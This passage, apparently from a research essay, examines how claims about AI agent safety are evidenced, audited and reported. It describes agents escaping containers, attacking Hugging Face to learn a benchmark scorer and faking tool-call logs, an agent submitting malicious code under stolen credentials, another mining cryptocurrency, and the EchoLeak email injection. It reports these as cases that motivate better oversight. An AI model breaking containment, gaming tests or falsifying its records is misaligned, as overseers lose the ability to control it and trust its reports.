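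Anthropic's summary score for computer-use safety also doesn't show whether the testing was live. A claim about live testing would count as *specified* only if the developer named the environment for each test and said whether the agent's actions could take effect outside it.

Reporting agent tests separately from chat tests is useful to readers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes results that OpenAI added to the GPT-5.6 system card. Attacks typed directly into a chat rarely worked, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A single combined score would have hidden the weakness that matters most to someone connecting the model to an inbox.

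## Who can check the claims, and with what evidence

Verifying a safety claim means checking it against evidence that would look different if the claim were false, without relying on the word of whoever made it. If a paper reports that its agent had no internet access, a network log can test the claim because it would show any connections to outside addresses. A letter from the lead author repeating the claim can't, because an honest author who was mistaken would write the same letter.

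A second team can confirm a benchmark score by rerunning the tasks and getting the same result. But the second team uses its own machines, so the rerun doesn't show what the first team's agent could access.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Released traces | Which tools the agent called and what they returned | Whether anyone was watching, and whether the set is complete |
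| Code and container settings | What an agent can reach under those settings | Whether the original runs used them |
| Network logs | Which addresses the agent contacted, even if it never reported them | Traffic that bypassed the logging point |
| Approval and stop records | Who allowed or refused which action, and when | Whether that person understood the action |
| Incident records | That somebody noticed a problem, and how they responded | Problems that nobody noticed |
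| Access for an evaluator | Answers to questions that the documents don't settle | Whatever the developer ruled out of scope |

Authors most often offer traces as evidence, but the traces of 280 runs would look the same whether an observer watched them all without pressing the stop button or nobody watched.

A trace can also be false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and found tool calls that the agents had faked in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the software that executes tool calls. In one transcript, an agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the output shown is "SPOOFTEST". The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. In October METR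 argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical.

Two records produced by different systems are much harder to fake than one. The ROME team traced its problem to the agent by matching a firewall's timestamps with its own training records. METR similarly checked whether its set of transcripts was complete by drawing 100 random messages that agents had posted and looking in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. An outsider could do the same with a paper's network log and traces. Even if all 100 samples matched, up to about 3% of the activity could still be missing, by the formula for clean trials.

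Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that someone harmed by an agent may have to get the evidence from the company they are complaining about. Their remedy uses a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file is altered. After each recorded action, the harness signs a hash of the log so far and sends it to the user. The company keeps the log, which may contain private data, but can't rewrite the part covered by the hash without detection. If it can't produce a matching log within three days of a complaint, it loses the case and a deposit.

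In tests on three benchmarks, this system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the harness recorded information such as user permissions as structured data instead of leaving it in the conversation. On clean runs, about 7% of its decisions to raise an alarm or give the all-clear were wrong. The design assumes that the agent can't tamper with the harness, but OpenAI's agents did. If a tool call is faked before it is hashed, the hash won't reveal the fake.

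### Twelve agent systems and the records they keep

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) audits the public documentation of 12 agent systems. Eleven are products or tools, such as Claude Code and Devin, and one is the harness of the OSWorld benchmark. The audit covers five kinds of record and one rule that depends on them, a submission gate. With this gate, a harness does not accept a task as finished until the trace contains evidence the harness can check, such as a passing test run.

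| Feature | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| File changes | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Structured log | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Test runs | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Screenshots | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Submission gate | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Only OSWorld and GitHub's Copilot coding agent have a full gate, and Copilot's largely depends on tests the customer has set up. Copilot is therefore the only one of the 11 systems in ordinary use that documents a gate. The others mostly collect the evidence and leave the user to look at it.

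Ng and colleagues distinguish hard evidence from soft. Evidence is hard if a fixed procedure can accept or reject it without trusting anything the model wrote. "All tests pass" in the agent's final message is soft, and rerunning the tests gives hard evidence. Their proposed log chains its entries together, so that the hash of entry *i* is

h_i = H(e_i, h_(i−1)),

where e_i is the content of the entry and H is the hash function. Changing one early entry changes every later hash. On its own this doesn't stop somebody who holds the whole log from editing it and recomputing the chain, which is why Hua and colleagues send the hashes to someone else as the run proceeds.

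The gates in the audit check whether a task is finished, not whether anyone supervised it, but the same mechanism would be useful for supervision claims. Gaps in a log can go unnoticed for months when nothing depends on it. If a harness blocks any email that lacks a recorded approval, then every email the agent sent through it has one, and an outsider who sees the code has a reason to believe that the approval records are complete.

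Ng and colleagues argue for gates and also chose which systems to audit. The audit scores only what the documentation describes. Its result is similar to what Shi and DiFranzo found in 63 documents, where traces were common and well-described checkpoints were rare.

### What the finished paper can't show

Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, argue that even a careful reviewer can't detect some faults from the finished submission alone. In a version of the argument adapted to agents, two teams submit identical papers and files, with no log of manual stops. The first team broke its approved plan, which required the log, while the second team followed its plan, which didn't require one. A reviewer who sees only the submissions has the same information about both teams and must give them the same verdict, so any definite verdict is wrong for one of them. The reviewer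 can safely conclude only that the files don't show whether either team followed its plan.

The missing evidence is a record of the plan, written before the runs. Waks and Glocker call their version a study contract. It lists the data, the comparisons, the expected runs, the evidence the team must provide and who approved the plan. If the plan has 24 runs and the paper reports 20 consistent results, a reader needs the contract to see that four runs are missing. When the paper makes a safety claim, those four could easily be runs that someone stopped because the agent was misbehaving.

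They also ran a small test with eight pairs of study files, each with one clean version and one containing a planted fault. Eighteen language-model judges read the files without the plan. They flagged 104 of the 144 faulty cases, abstained on 32 and failed to return a usable answer on eight. They never called a faulty version clean. Their success depended heavily on the kind of fault:

- Six of the faults left a contradiction in the files, such as unequal computing budgets or a claim broader than its evidence. Between 16 and 18 of the 18 judges caught each of these.
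- Two of the faults left only a gap, such as a required file that was never produced. Two judges caught one of them and one judge caught the other.

An automatic checker with access to the approved plan caught all eight. Waks and Glocker acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the checker also had the rule for the specific fault it was looking for. They also wrote all eight pairs. But the logical argument doesn't depend on the test, and the distinction between contradictions and gaps seems to fit agent papers. A reviewer may well notice that a "sealed" sandbox loads live web pages, but it is much easier to miss that a paper never describes its supervision.

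### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Outsiders with more access can check claims at the developer's offices. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They had access to over 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

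OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set over-represented agents that attacked. METR described this gap in its draft reports, and OpenAI responded by inviting the team back and providing 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR estimates that its final data covers slightly over 90% of agents' activity on that board in the week of the attack.

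Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading and checked what they could by hand. The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. In one case, an agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis agent did not say explicitly that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so a model involved in the attack was helping to investigate it. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled METR.

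METR concluded that the agents had broken in mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers, which was the obvious explanation. Many had decided, often correctly, that their task was impossible. They had already worked out how to generate the code that proves success, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting it the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so they could have cheated successfully without the attack.

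The limits of the investigation matter more than its findings for claims about containment and supervision. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the agents and their behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. On the disclosure scale, the agents' behaviour is therefore *independently checked*, at least for that week, but OpenAI is still the only source for the account of its sandbox and alerts.

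OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work, and it allowed no more than thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning. METR says it lost nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. In a footnote, it adds that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. In proposals that The Decoder describes, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

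### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the dangers of the company's own models. Claude reviewed one of the assessments, but this is not an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's model. METR reviewed the part on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. That subject is not closely related to agent experiments, but METR's review is a rare case in which an outsider compared a company's public statement with the private evidence behind it.

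Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it as the point when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI a plausible cause. The public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

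The public sentence was arguably true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left readers thinking the threshold was some way off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A paper would mislead in the same way if it reported "no serious incidents" after its authors had argued for a week about whether one incident was serious.

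Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers cannot check it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

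Readers can check part of the case. METR used benchmark scores to estimate a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, and outsiders can't rerun the tests on those models. For the rest of the case, readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator with the same files might disagree, and the public couldn't tell who was right.

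The terms have varied between METR projects. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block publication altogether.

| METR's work | What it could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, August | Transcripts, messages and nine researchers | Redact non-public information, but not the scope and terms |
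| Anthropic on misalignment, October | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Block publication or redact; it did neither |
| Anthropic on acceleration, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information, but not the fact of having done so |

The veto may have made the reviewers more careful even though the company didn't use it. But METR has published unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions.

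### Legal duties

Most sentences about safety in agent papers carry no specific legal duty. A few laws do apply to the largest developers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As enacted in 2025, it forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can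 and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare the redacted and full versions, much as METR did.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and to use independent evaluators except in certain cases. Under the AI Act, which is binding, the European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences such as supplying misleading information. The public may see only a summary of the reports.

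Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act was written for the typical agent paper. SB 53 doesn't cover a university team that builds a harness around somebody else's model and writes that "humans supervised all runs", and the AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. The university's rules on research misconduct may apply if the sentence is a deliberate lie, but probably no rule applies if it is only vague.

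Securities law can apply more broadly than AI law to a company that sells shares, because investors can sue over material misstatements in offering documents. Cotra notes that Anthropic stated in such a filing that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. Five days after METR's reports, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

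California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state alleges the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The allegation, so far unproven, is about what OpenAI did and not only how it described it. A lawsuit can produce evidence that a voluntary investigation can't, because each side in an American civil case can generally compel the other to hand over relevant documents. The state will have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, a question METR agreed not to examine.

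### Does secrecy justify withholding the evidence?

Developers who keep safety evidence to themselves usually cite security or competition. The argument needs several premises, and they are not equally strong.

Some of the evidence contains secrets worth protecting. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and says that other safety material could help malicious actors. An exact account of how agents escaped a sandbox could also help someone repeat the escape before others have fixed the same flaw. But the case for secrecy is weak for most of the information missing from agent papers. It's hard to see what a competitor would gain from learning, for example, that one author watched 280 of 400 runs and pressed stop seven times.

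METR's reports suggest that confidential material can be separated from the rest of the evidence. When OpenAI would not release a passage of a model's reasoning, METR paraphrased it and marked the paraphrase. For Anthropic, it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. However, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Papers on web agents will rarely have this problem. They are more likely to raise privacy concerns, because traces from live websites or real inboxes can contain other people's data, but researchers can remove names and keep the tool calls.

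One argument for secrecy is that an auditor would leak the material. Auditors are certainly targets. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an address that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group got anything sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Two incidents can't establish how risky auditors are in general, and companies can reduce the risk by keeping the material on site. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company evidently doesn't accept that an auditor would leak, so its case for secrecy only supports withholding material from the public.

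*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) disputes the premise behind confidential access, that the public doesn't need to see the evidence if an auditor has seen it. Cotra works at METR and was one of the investigators at OpenAI. Cotra argues that auditing works when there are settled methods and standard claims to test, and that neither exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers can't develop standards if they can see only an evaluator's verdict.

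The objection is much stronger for some claims than for others. Whether a container had a route to the internet on a given night is a factual question with an established test, and most people would accept one competent auditor's confidential answer. Deciding whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold meant weighing ambiguous evidence, and having a trusted reader review that evidence in confidence is a poor substitute for open argument. Claims about supervision fall somewhere in between. An auditor can confirm from logs that a person approved each payment, but others may want to judge for themselves whether that person was in any position to notice a bad one.

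Confidential audits also take a lot of staff time. Eleven weeks of work by two and a half people is not feasible for a conference paper with four authors, and there are far too few evaluators to audit every such paper. But a team that size seldom has trade secrets on the scale of Anthropic's, so it has less need for an auditor and can publish the container settings, the network log and a list of who watched which runs.

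## Proposed reporting standards for agent research

NeurIPS and ICML don't specifically ask authors for container settings, network logs or a list of who watched which runs. Several groups have proposed standard forms that would collect some of this information. Most of the forms describe a product, an evaluation or an accident, so only some of their questions apply to an experiment reported in a paper.

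### Agent cards

Two formats are called "agent cards". One is the 45-field card that Staufer and colleagues fill in for each product in the AI Agent Index. It covers approvals, monitoring, stop controls, sandboxing, conduct on the web and outside testing. Because the researchers compile the cards themselves, the format doesn't depend on developers adopting it.

A filled field averages only 14 words, the length of "Runs in a container with network access off unless the user turns it on." The fields also describe the product a customer gets, so an author could truthfully record that an agent has a stop button even if nobody was available to press it during the benchmark.

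The other format is *Agent Cards*, a template from the Exgentic project that a developer fills in and publishes with the agent. Its seven sections cover what the agent is, its architecture, models, supported environments, evaluation results and limitations, and how to run it. The format exists because two agents with the same score can differ greatly in cost and in how they fail. No section covers supervision or containment. A developer could describe both under "architecture", but a reader wouldn't notice if they were missing. The template's Hugging Face page shows 27 downloads in a month, though people can copy a template without downloading it.

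### Forms for reporting an evaluation

*EvalCards* (2025) proposes a standard document for reporting evaluations of general-purpose models. It should help readers find the conditions of an evaluation, recognise unsupported claims and learn how to challenge them. The format is preliminary, and its usefulness is unproven. The paper suggests comparing a concise version with a detailed one on how well readers understand them and how much work they take to write. The other forms would be worth testing this way too.

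*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later project with almost the same name, combines a reporting format with run data and information about the benchmark, and presents them differently to different kinds of reader. It is a "permissive reporting standard" rather than a fixed checklist, so a card with gaps is presumably still valid. That should make the standard easier to adopt, but it also puts less pressure on authors to disclose awkward facts.

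*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) offers benchmark developers the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers whether a benchmark's scoring is valid and what its documentation should report. Its items draw on the researchers' experience, good practice in existing benchmarks, known faults in others and advice from specialist fields. Such a checklist should catch faults like a safety benchmark counting stalled runs as safe. However, valid scoring does not show who supervised the runs.

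The most detailed of these proposals is for auditors. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, would have them report six things:

- who they are and what expertise they have;
- what they evaluated, including whether it was the model or the harness;
- how they did it;
- what access, time and money they had;
- how the developer chose and paid them;
- who reviewed the result.

Auditors would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They could publish all this separately or as part of a system card. The proposal does not specify who should receive it.

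Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025 to see how much of this evaluators already disclose, giving each item 0, 1 or 2. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on their limitations (1.30) and on what they evaluated (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on how auditors were chosen and paid (0.15). None stated what would make its findings obsolete, such as a change to the system's components. This is a serious gap for agents, because a harness can change every week. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so an auditor who wrote that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for the item on review.

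The same paper checked 21 governance frameworks, including the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's framework recommends reporting eight of the nine items (six features plus justifications, assumptions and limitations). It omits the auditors' access and resources, which only two of the 21 frameworks cover. This result dates from April 2025 and concerns AI evaluation in general, so it doesn't reflect any guidance on agents that NIST has issued since then.

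### Matching each claim to its evidence

*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) presents a harness called Praxa and lays out the evidence for it in a claim-by-evidence matrix. Each claim has a row, and the columns are six stages of evidence: a written rule, local software tests, a controlled experiment with a real model, a benchmark threshold, a reviewed decision to put the system into service, and observation in use. Each mark applies to a specified software version, and evidence for one claim doesn't count towards another.

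Praxa's results show why this is useful. The harness passed all 1,027 of its unit tests, which check small pieces of code. In a separate pilot, the version with an added reliability layer completed 17 of 36 trials, the same number as the version without it, and used 37% more input tokens. A summary saying only that Praxa passed extensive testing would be true but would omit this null result. The matrix lists the result in its own row and marks the planned confirmatory studies as on hold.

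An agent paper could list its containment and supervision claims in a table, with one row for "the agent could not reach outside addresses" and another for "a person watched every run". A configuration file would support the containment claim at the earliest stage, and an attempt to connect to an outside address from inside the container would move it to a later stage. Neither would support the supervision claim. A connection test from March wouldn't cover runs in June if somebody had changed the container in between.

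Creadore applied the matrix to their own system. The raw test transcripts are not public, so outsiders can see how the claims relate to the evidence but can't check much of the evidence.

### Records that explain an accident

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from what an investigator would need to know after an incident. They trace incidents to the system's design, its circumstances (such as a malicious web page) and errors in how the agent processed a task. They then distinguish what an incident report should include from what a developer should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

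| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times |
| The system | Exact version, public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Change logs, evaluation results and, in severe cases, access to the system |
| Tools | What each tool let the agent do and reach, and whether it needed a login | What the agent did with it, whose credentials it used, and the tool's state before and after |

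EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and extract confidential data without the user doing anything. It is unclear from the public advisories whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These faults need different fixes, and investigators would need the logs and the model's reasoning to tell them apart.

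Logs also have to last until someone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer when it detected policy violations. Peer review often takes months, so a research team that relied on the provider's copy might no longer have the logs when a reviewer asked about them. The list has no separate entry for human approvals or stops, although a complete harness log might contain them.

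The framework is meant for developers, companies that deploy agents, and incident investigators. Ezell and colleagues tried it on EchoLeak using only public information.

### SAFE, a proposed exchange for incident reports

More companies back the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) than any other proposal. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition formed on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

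As Axios describes the draft, members would report an incident when an AI system gets into a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the prompts, traces, tool calls, permissions and credentials involved. "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", according to the draft, and neither does a belief that the target was simulated. The draft would therefore cover Anthropic's runs in which Claude mistook real companies for part of an exercise.

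Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines from the draft:

- Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a "credible" exposure of data.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.
- They provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

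The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a group that would analyse the reports for recurring failures and recommend controls. SAFE's reviews would cover monitoring and human operations as well as models and tools.

The near-miss rule could have made a difference at OpenAI, where staff noticed forbidden internet access in late May. If that had counted as a near miss, a confidential report would have been due by early June, more than a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. ROME's agent mined cryptocurrency on its own team's training hardware, and the paper does not establish who controlled the outside address it connected to, so this might not be reportable under the list Axios gives. An agent's use of fake identities to pressure a volunteer, as in AISI's test, would not clearly be reportable either, because the target was a person, not a computer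 system.

SAFE is still a draft, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as a request for comments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the Alliance when it published the draft, so two of the companies whose tests prompted the proposal would have had no duty under it. Independent researchers could take part. A smaller project, FLARE-AI, is meant to help people who find a flaw in someone else's system send the right details to the right company. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes a working demonstration.

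*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting incident reports doesn't reduce risk unless somebody works out what caused the incidents, and it describes this kind of analysis as at an early stage in AI safety.

### Coverage and gaps

In this table, a dash means that the topic is outside what the proposal sets out to document.

| Proposal | Safety tests | Supervision | Containment | Live-web conduct | Incidents |
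|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index card | Yes | For the product | For the product | For the product | Yes |
| *Agent Cards* template | Failure data | – | – | – | Known failure modes |
| *EvalCards* | Conditions of the evaluation | – | – | – | – |
| Audit cards | Who tested, how, with what access | – | – | – | – |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Validity of the scoring | – | – | – | – |
| Claim-by-evidence matrix | If given a row | If given a row | If given a row | If given a row | If given a row |
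| Ezell and colleagues | The developer's results | Only through logs | Tools, access, credentials | Actions on sites and in accounts | Yes |
| SAFE | – | In reviews of incidents | Permissions and credentials | Unauthorised access | Yes |

The Index card covers the most topics, but it describes a finished product. The two incident proposals apply only after an incident or near miss. None of the eight is designed to record how many of a paper's own runs a person watched, or how often that person intervened. They also don't cover whether outsiders agreed to take part in an experiment.

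### A nine-question disclosure form

The form below is a synthesis of these proposals and the gaps between them. It has no official standing, and nobody has tested it.

1. *Setup.* Which model, harness, tools and safeguards did you use, and did the same setup produce the capability scores?
2. *Safety test.* What harm did you test for, how many runs reached the point where it was possible, and in how many did it occur?
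3. *Watching.* Who watched the runs, how many did they watch live, and what could they see?
4. *Stopping.* Which actions had to wait for approval, and how often did someone refuse one or stop a run?
5. *Reach.* Which addresses and shared services could the agent reach, what enforced the limits, and how did you check them?
6. *Credentials.* Which accounts, keys and money did the agent have?
7. *Outsiders.* Which live websites or people outside the team did it contact, what could it change there, and who had agreed to this?
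8. *Unexpected events.* What happened that you had not planned, including in pilots and training, in how many runs out of how many? How many runs' logs did you check?
9. *Evidence.* Which records have you kept or published, and has anyone outside the team examined them?

"None" and "not checked" should be separate answers, for the same reason that the Index separates "None" from "None found". A team whose agent could take a hard-to-reverse action might add the action-path diagnostic for that one action.

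The next table fills in the form using two candid accounts, Magentic-One's section on risks and the ROME paper's description of its sandbox and the incident. Neither team had such a form, so a gap in the table doesn't mean that a team refused to answer.

| Question | Magentic-One | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Setup | Names the models and the main safeguards | Names the model and sandbox software; the incident came during training |
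| 2. Safety test | Describes behaviour that came up in other runs, not a planned test | The same |
| 3. Watching | People monitored logs "during and after" runs; no number of people or runs | A firewall raised the alarm, and people investigated afterwards |
| 4. Stopping | Observers may have stopped some attempts to contact outsiders; no count | Nobody stopped the outside connection or the mining before it began |
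| 5. Reach | Containers, and a network block that kept an agent off the real Reddit | A network policy for each sandbox, not reconciled with the outside connection |
| 6. Credentials | Some accounts were perhaps missing; unclear which | The agent could use processors meant for training |
| 7. Outsiders | Public websites for two benchmarks; agents accepted website terms on their own | An outside address, with no word on who controlled it |
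| 8. Unexpected events | Four kinds, one of them in "a handful of cases"; no total | Two serious behaviours; no number of runs |
| 9. Evidence | No record of the observers' stops | Logs matched to firewall alerts, but not available to readers |

Both accounts describe what the agents did much better than the conditions they did it under. Neither reports any rates. The form would probably have helped most with ROME's answer on reach, because the team would have had to state what enforced the network limits a few lines away from its description of an incident in which those limits failed.

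### Whether conferences should require a form

The case for making authors fill in a form like this one depends on four premises:

- Authors know the answers or can find them without much work.
- They leave the answers out mainly because nobody asks.
- If somebody asked, they would answer specifically and honestly.
- Reviewers or readers would make use of the answers.

Authors know which accounts they gave an agent and roughly who was monitoring it, but they may not know whether it contacted an unexpected address. The ROME team learned that its agent had done so only when a firewall raised an alert. The form therefore also includes a field for the number of runs whose logs authors checked.

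Impact statements became less common after NeurIPS stopped requiring them, which suggests that authors omit what nobody asks for. Page limits and embarrassment are other possible explanations. One expert whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed for *Audit Cards* said evaluators leave out details about themselves because they lack time or think the technical description is enough. A required field would address all of these reasons except embarrassment.

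The weakest premise is that researchers will answer specifically and honestly. NeurIPS required impact statements in 2020, and many of them were vague. A question that requires a number is harder to answer vaguely, and "280 of 400 runs" can be checked against a log, unlike "human supervision". But a form can't ensure honesty. Staufer and colleagues concede this about audit cards, but say other fields handle the same problem with formal scrutiny and occasional legal action, and conferences have little of either.

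Some evidence suggests that readers would use the answers. Reviewers' questions led Jha and colleagues to audit their agents' network connections. But the experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* said that evaluation reports mostly inform other evaluators and that policymakers tend to read them only at a high level. Other researchers are the main audience for a conference paper anyway.

This evidence seems enough to justify a trial. A conference could assign the form to a random half of its agent papers and compare how many safety claims in each half reach the *specified* level. The evidence isn't enough to show that a form would make the experiments safer, and a conference's rule wouldn't apply to company reports or papers released only as preprints.

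### Objections and replies

#### Small groups would bear the cost

The *Audit Cards* paper acknowledges an objection to its own proposal, that thorough reporting takes time small organisations may not have. Supporters can reply that the information can go into a document the team is already writing. The amount of work also depends more on the experiment than on the size of the team. Two students who ran an agent in a container with no network connection could answer the questions on reach and outsiders in a sentence. A team that sent agents to 100 live websites would need much longer, but it also put more people at risk. A conference should measure how long the form takes to complete before making it compulsory. This is easy to do, and *EvalCards* proposes it for its own format.

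#### Authors would just tick boxes

Some researchers would fill in a reporting form with reassuring phrases. The scoring in *Audit Cards* suggests a partial remedy, giving full credit for a candid "nobody reviewed this" and none for a reassuring phrase. That removes one reason to write the phrase, but it doesn't make anyone supervise an agent more closely. Researchers whose papers were flagged for ethics rarely changed their methods when they resubmitted. The remedy therefore works if the form is meant to inform readers, but not if it is meant to change what researchers do.

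#### Disclosure would expose weaknesses

An exact account of a sandbox's flaw could help an attacker if other people use the same software. Staufer and colleagues point to redaction as a simple and well-established answer, and SAFE would keep its first reports confidential. *Safe for Whom?*, an essay by Gabriel Accascina on CircleID, argues that individual reports should stay confidential but the lessons should be public by default. It also argues that the organisation whose system failed should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe, since embarrassment can easily be mistaken for a security concern.

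Agent failures often involve no security hole that would need to be kept secret. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who says that these failures are often a matter of behaviour, with no patch to issue. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news.

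#### Candour would be punished

SAFE's drafters took their model from aviation. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. Accascina used it after misunderstanding a garbled radio call and briefly entering controlled airspace without clearance, and received limited immunity because the violation was inadvertent and promptly reported. SAFE cannot offer such protection, and it has no public body in NASA's role. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback" from companies, but Nvidia helped write the draft, and the companies with the most to disclose had not joined.

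A reader commented under the essay that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it, whereas outsiders often learn of an AI incident only when the developer chooses to tell them. Accascina agreed but replied that a common system of record would still be better than none. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers mandatory thresholds as well as voluntary channels, so that designers don't have to rely only on developers' goodwill.

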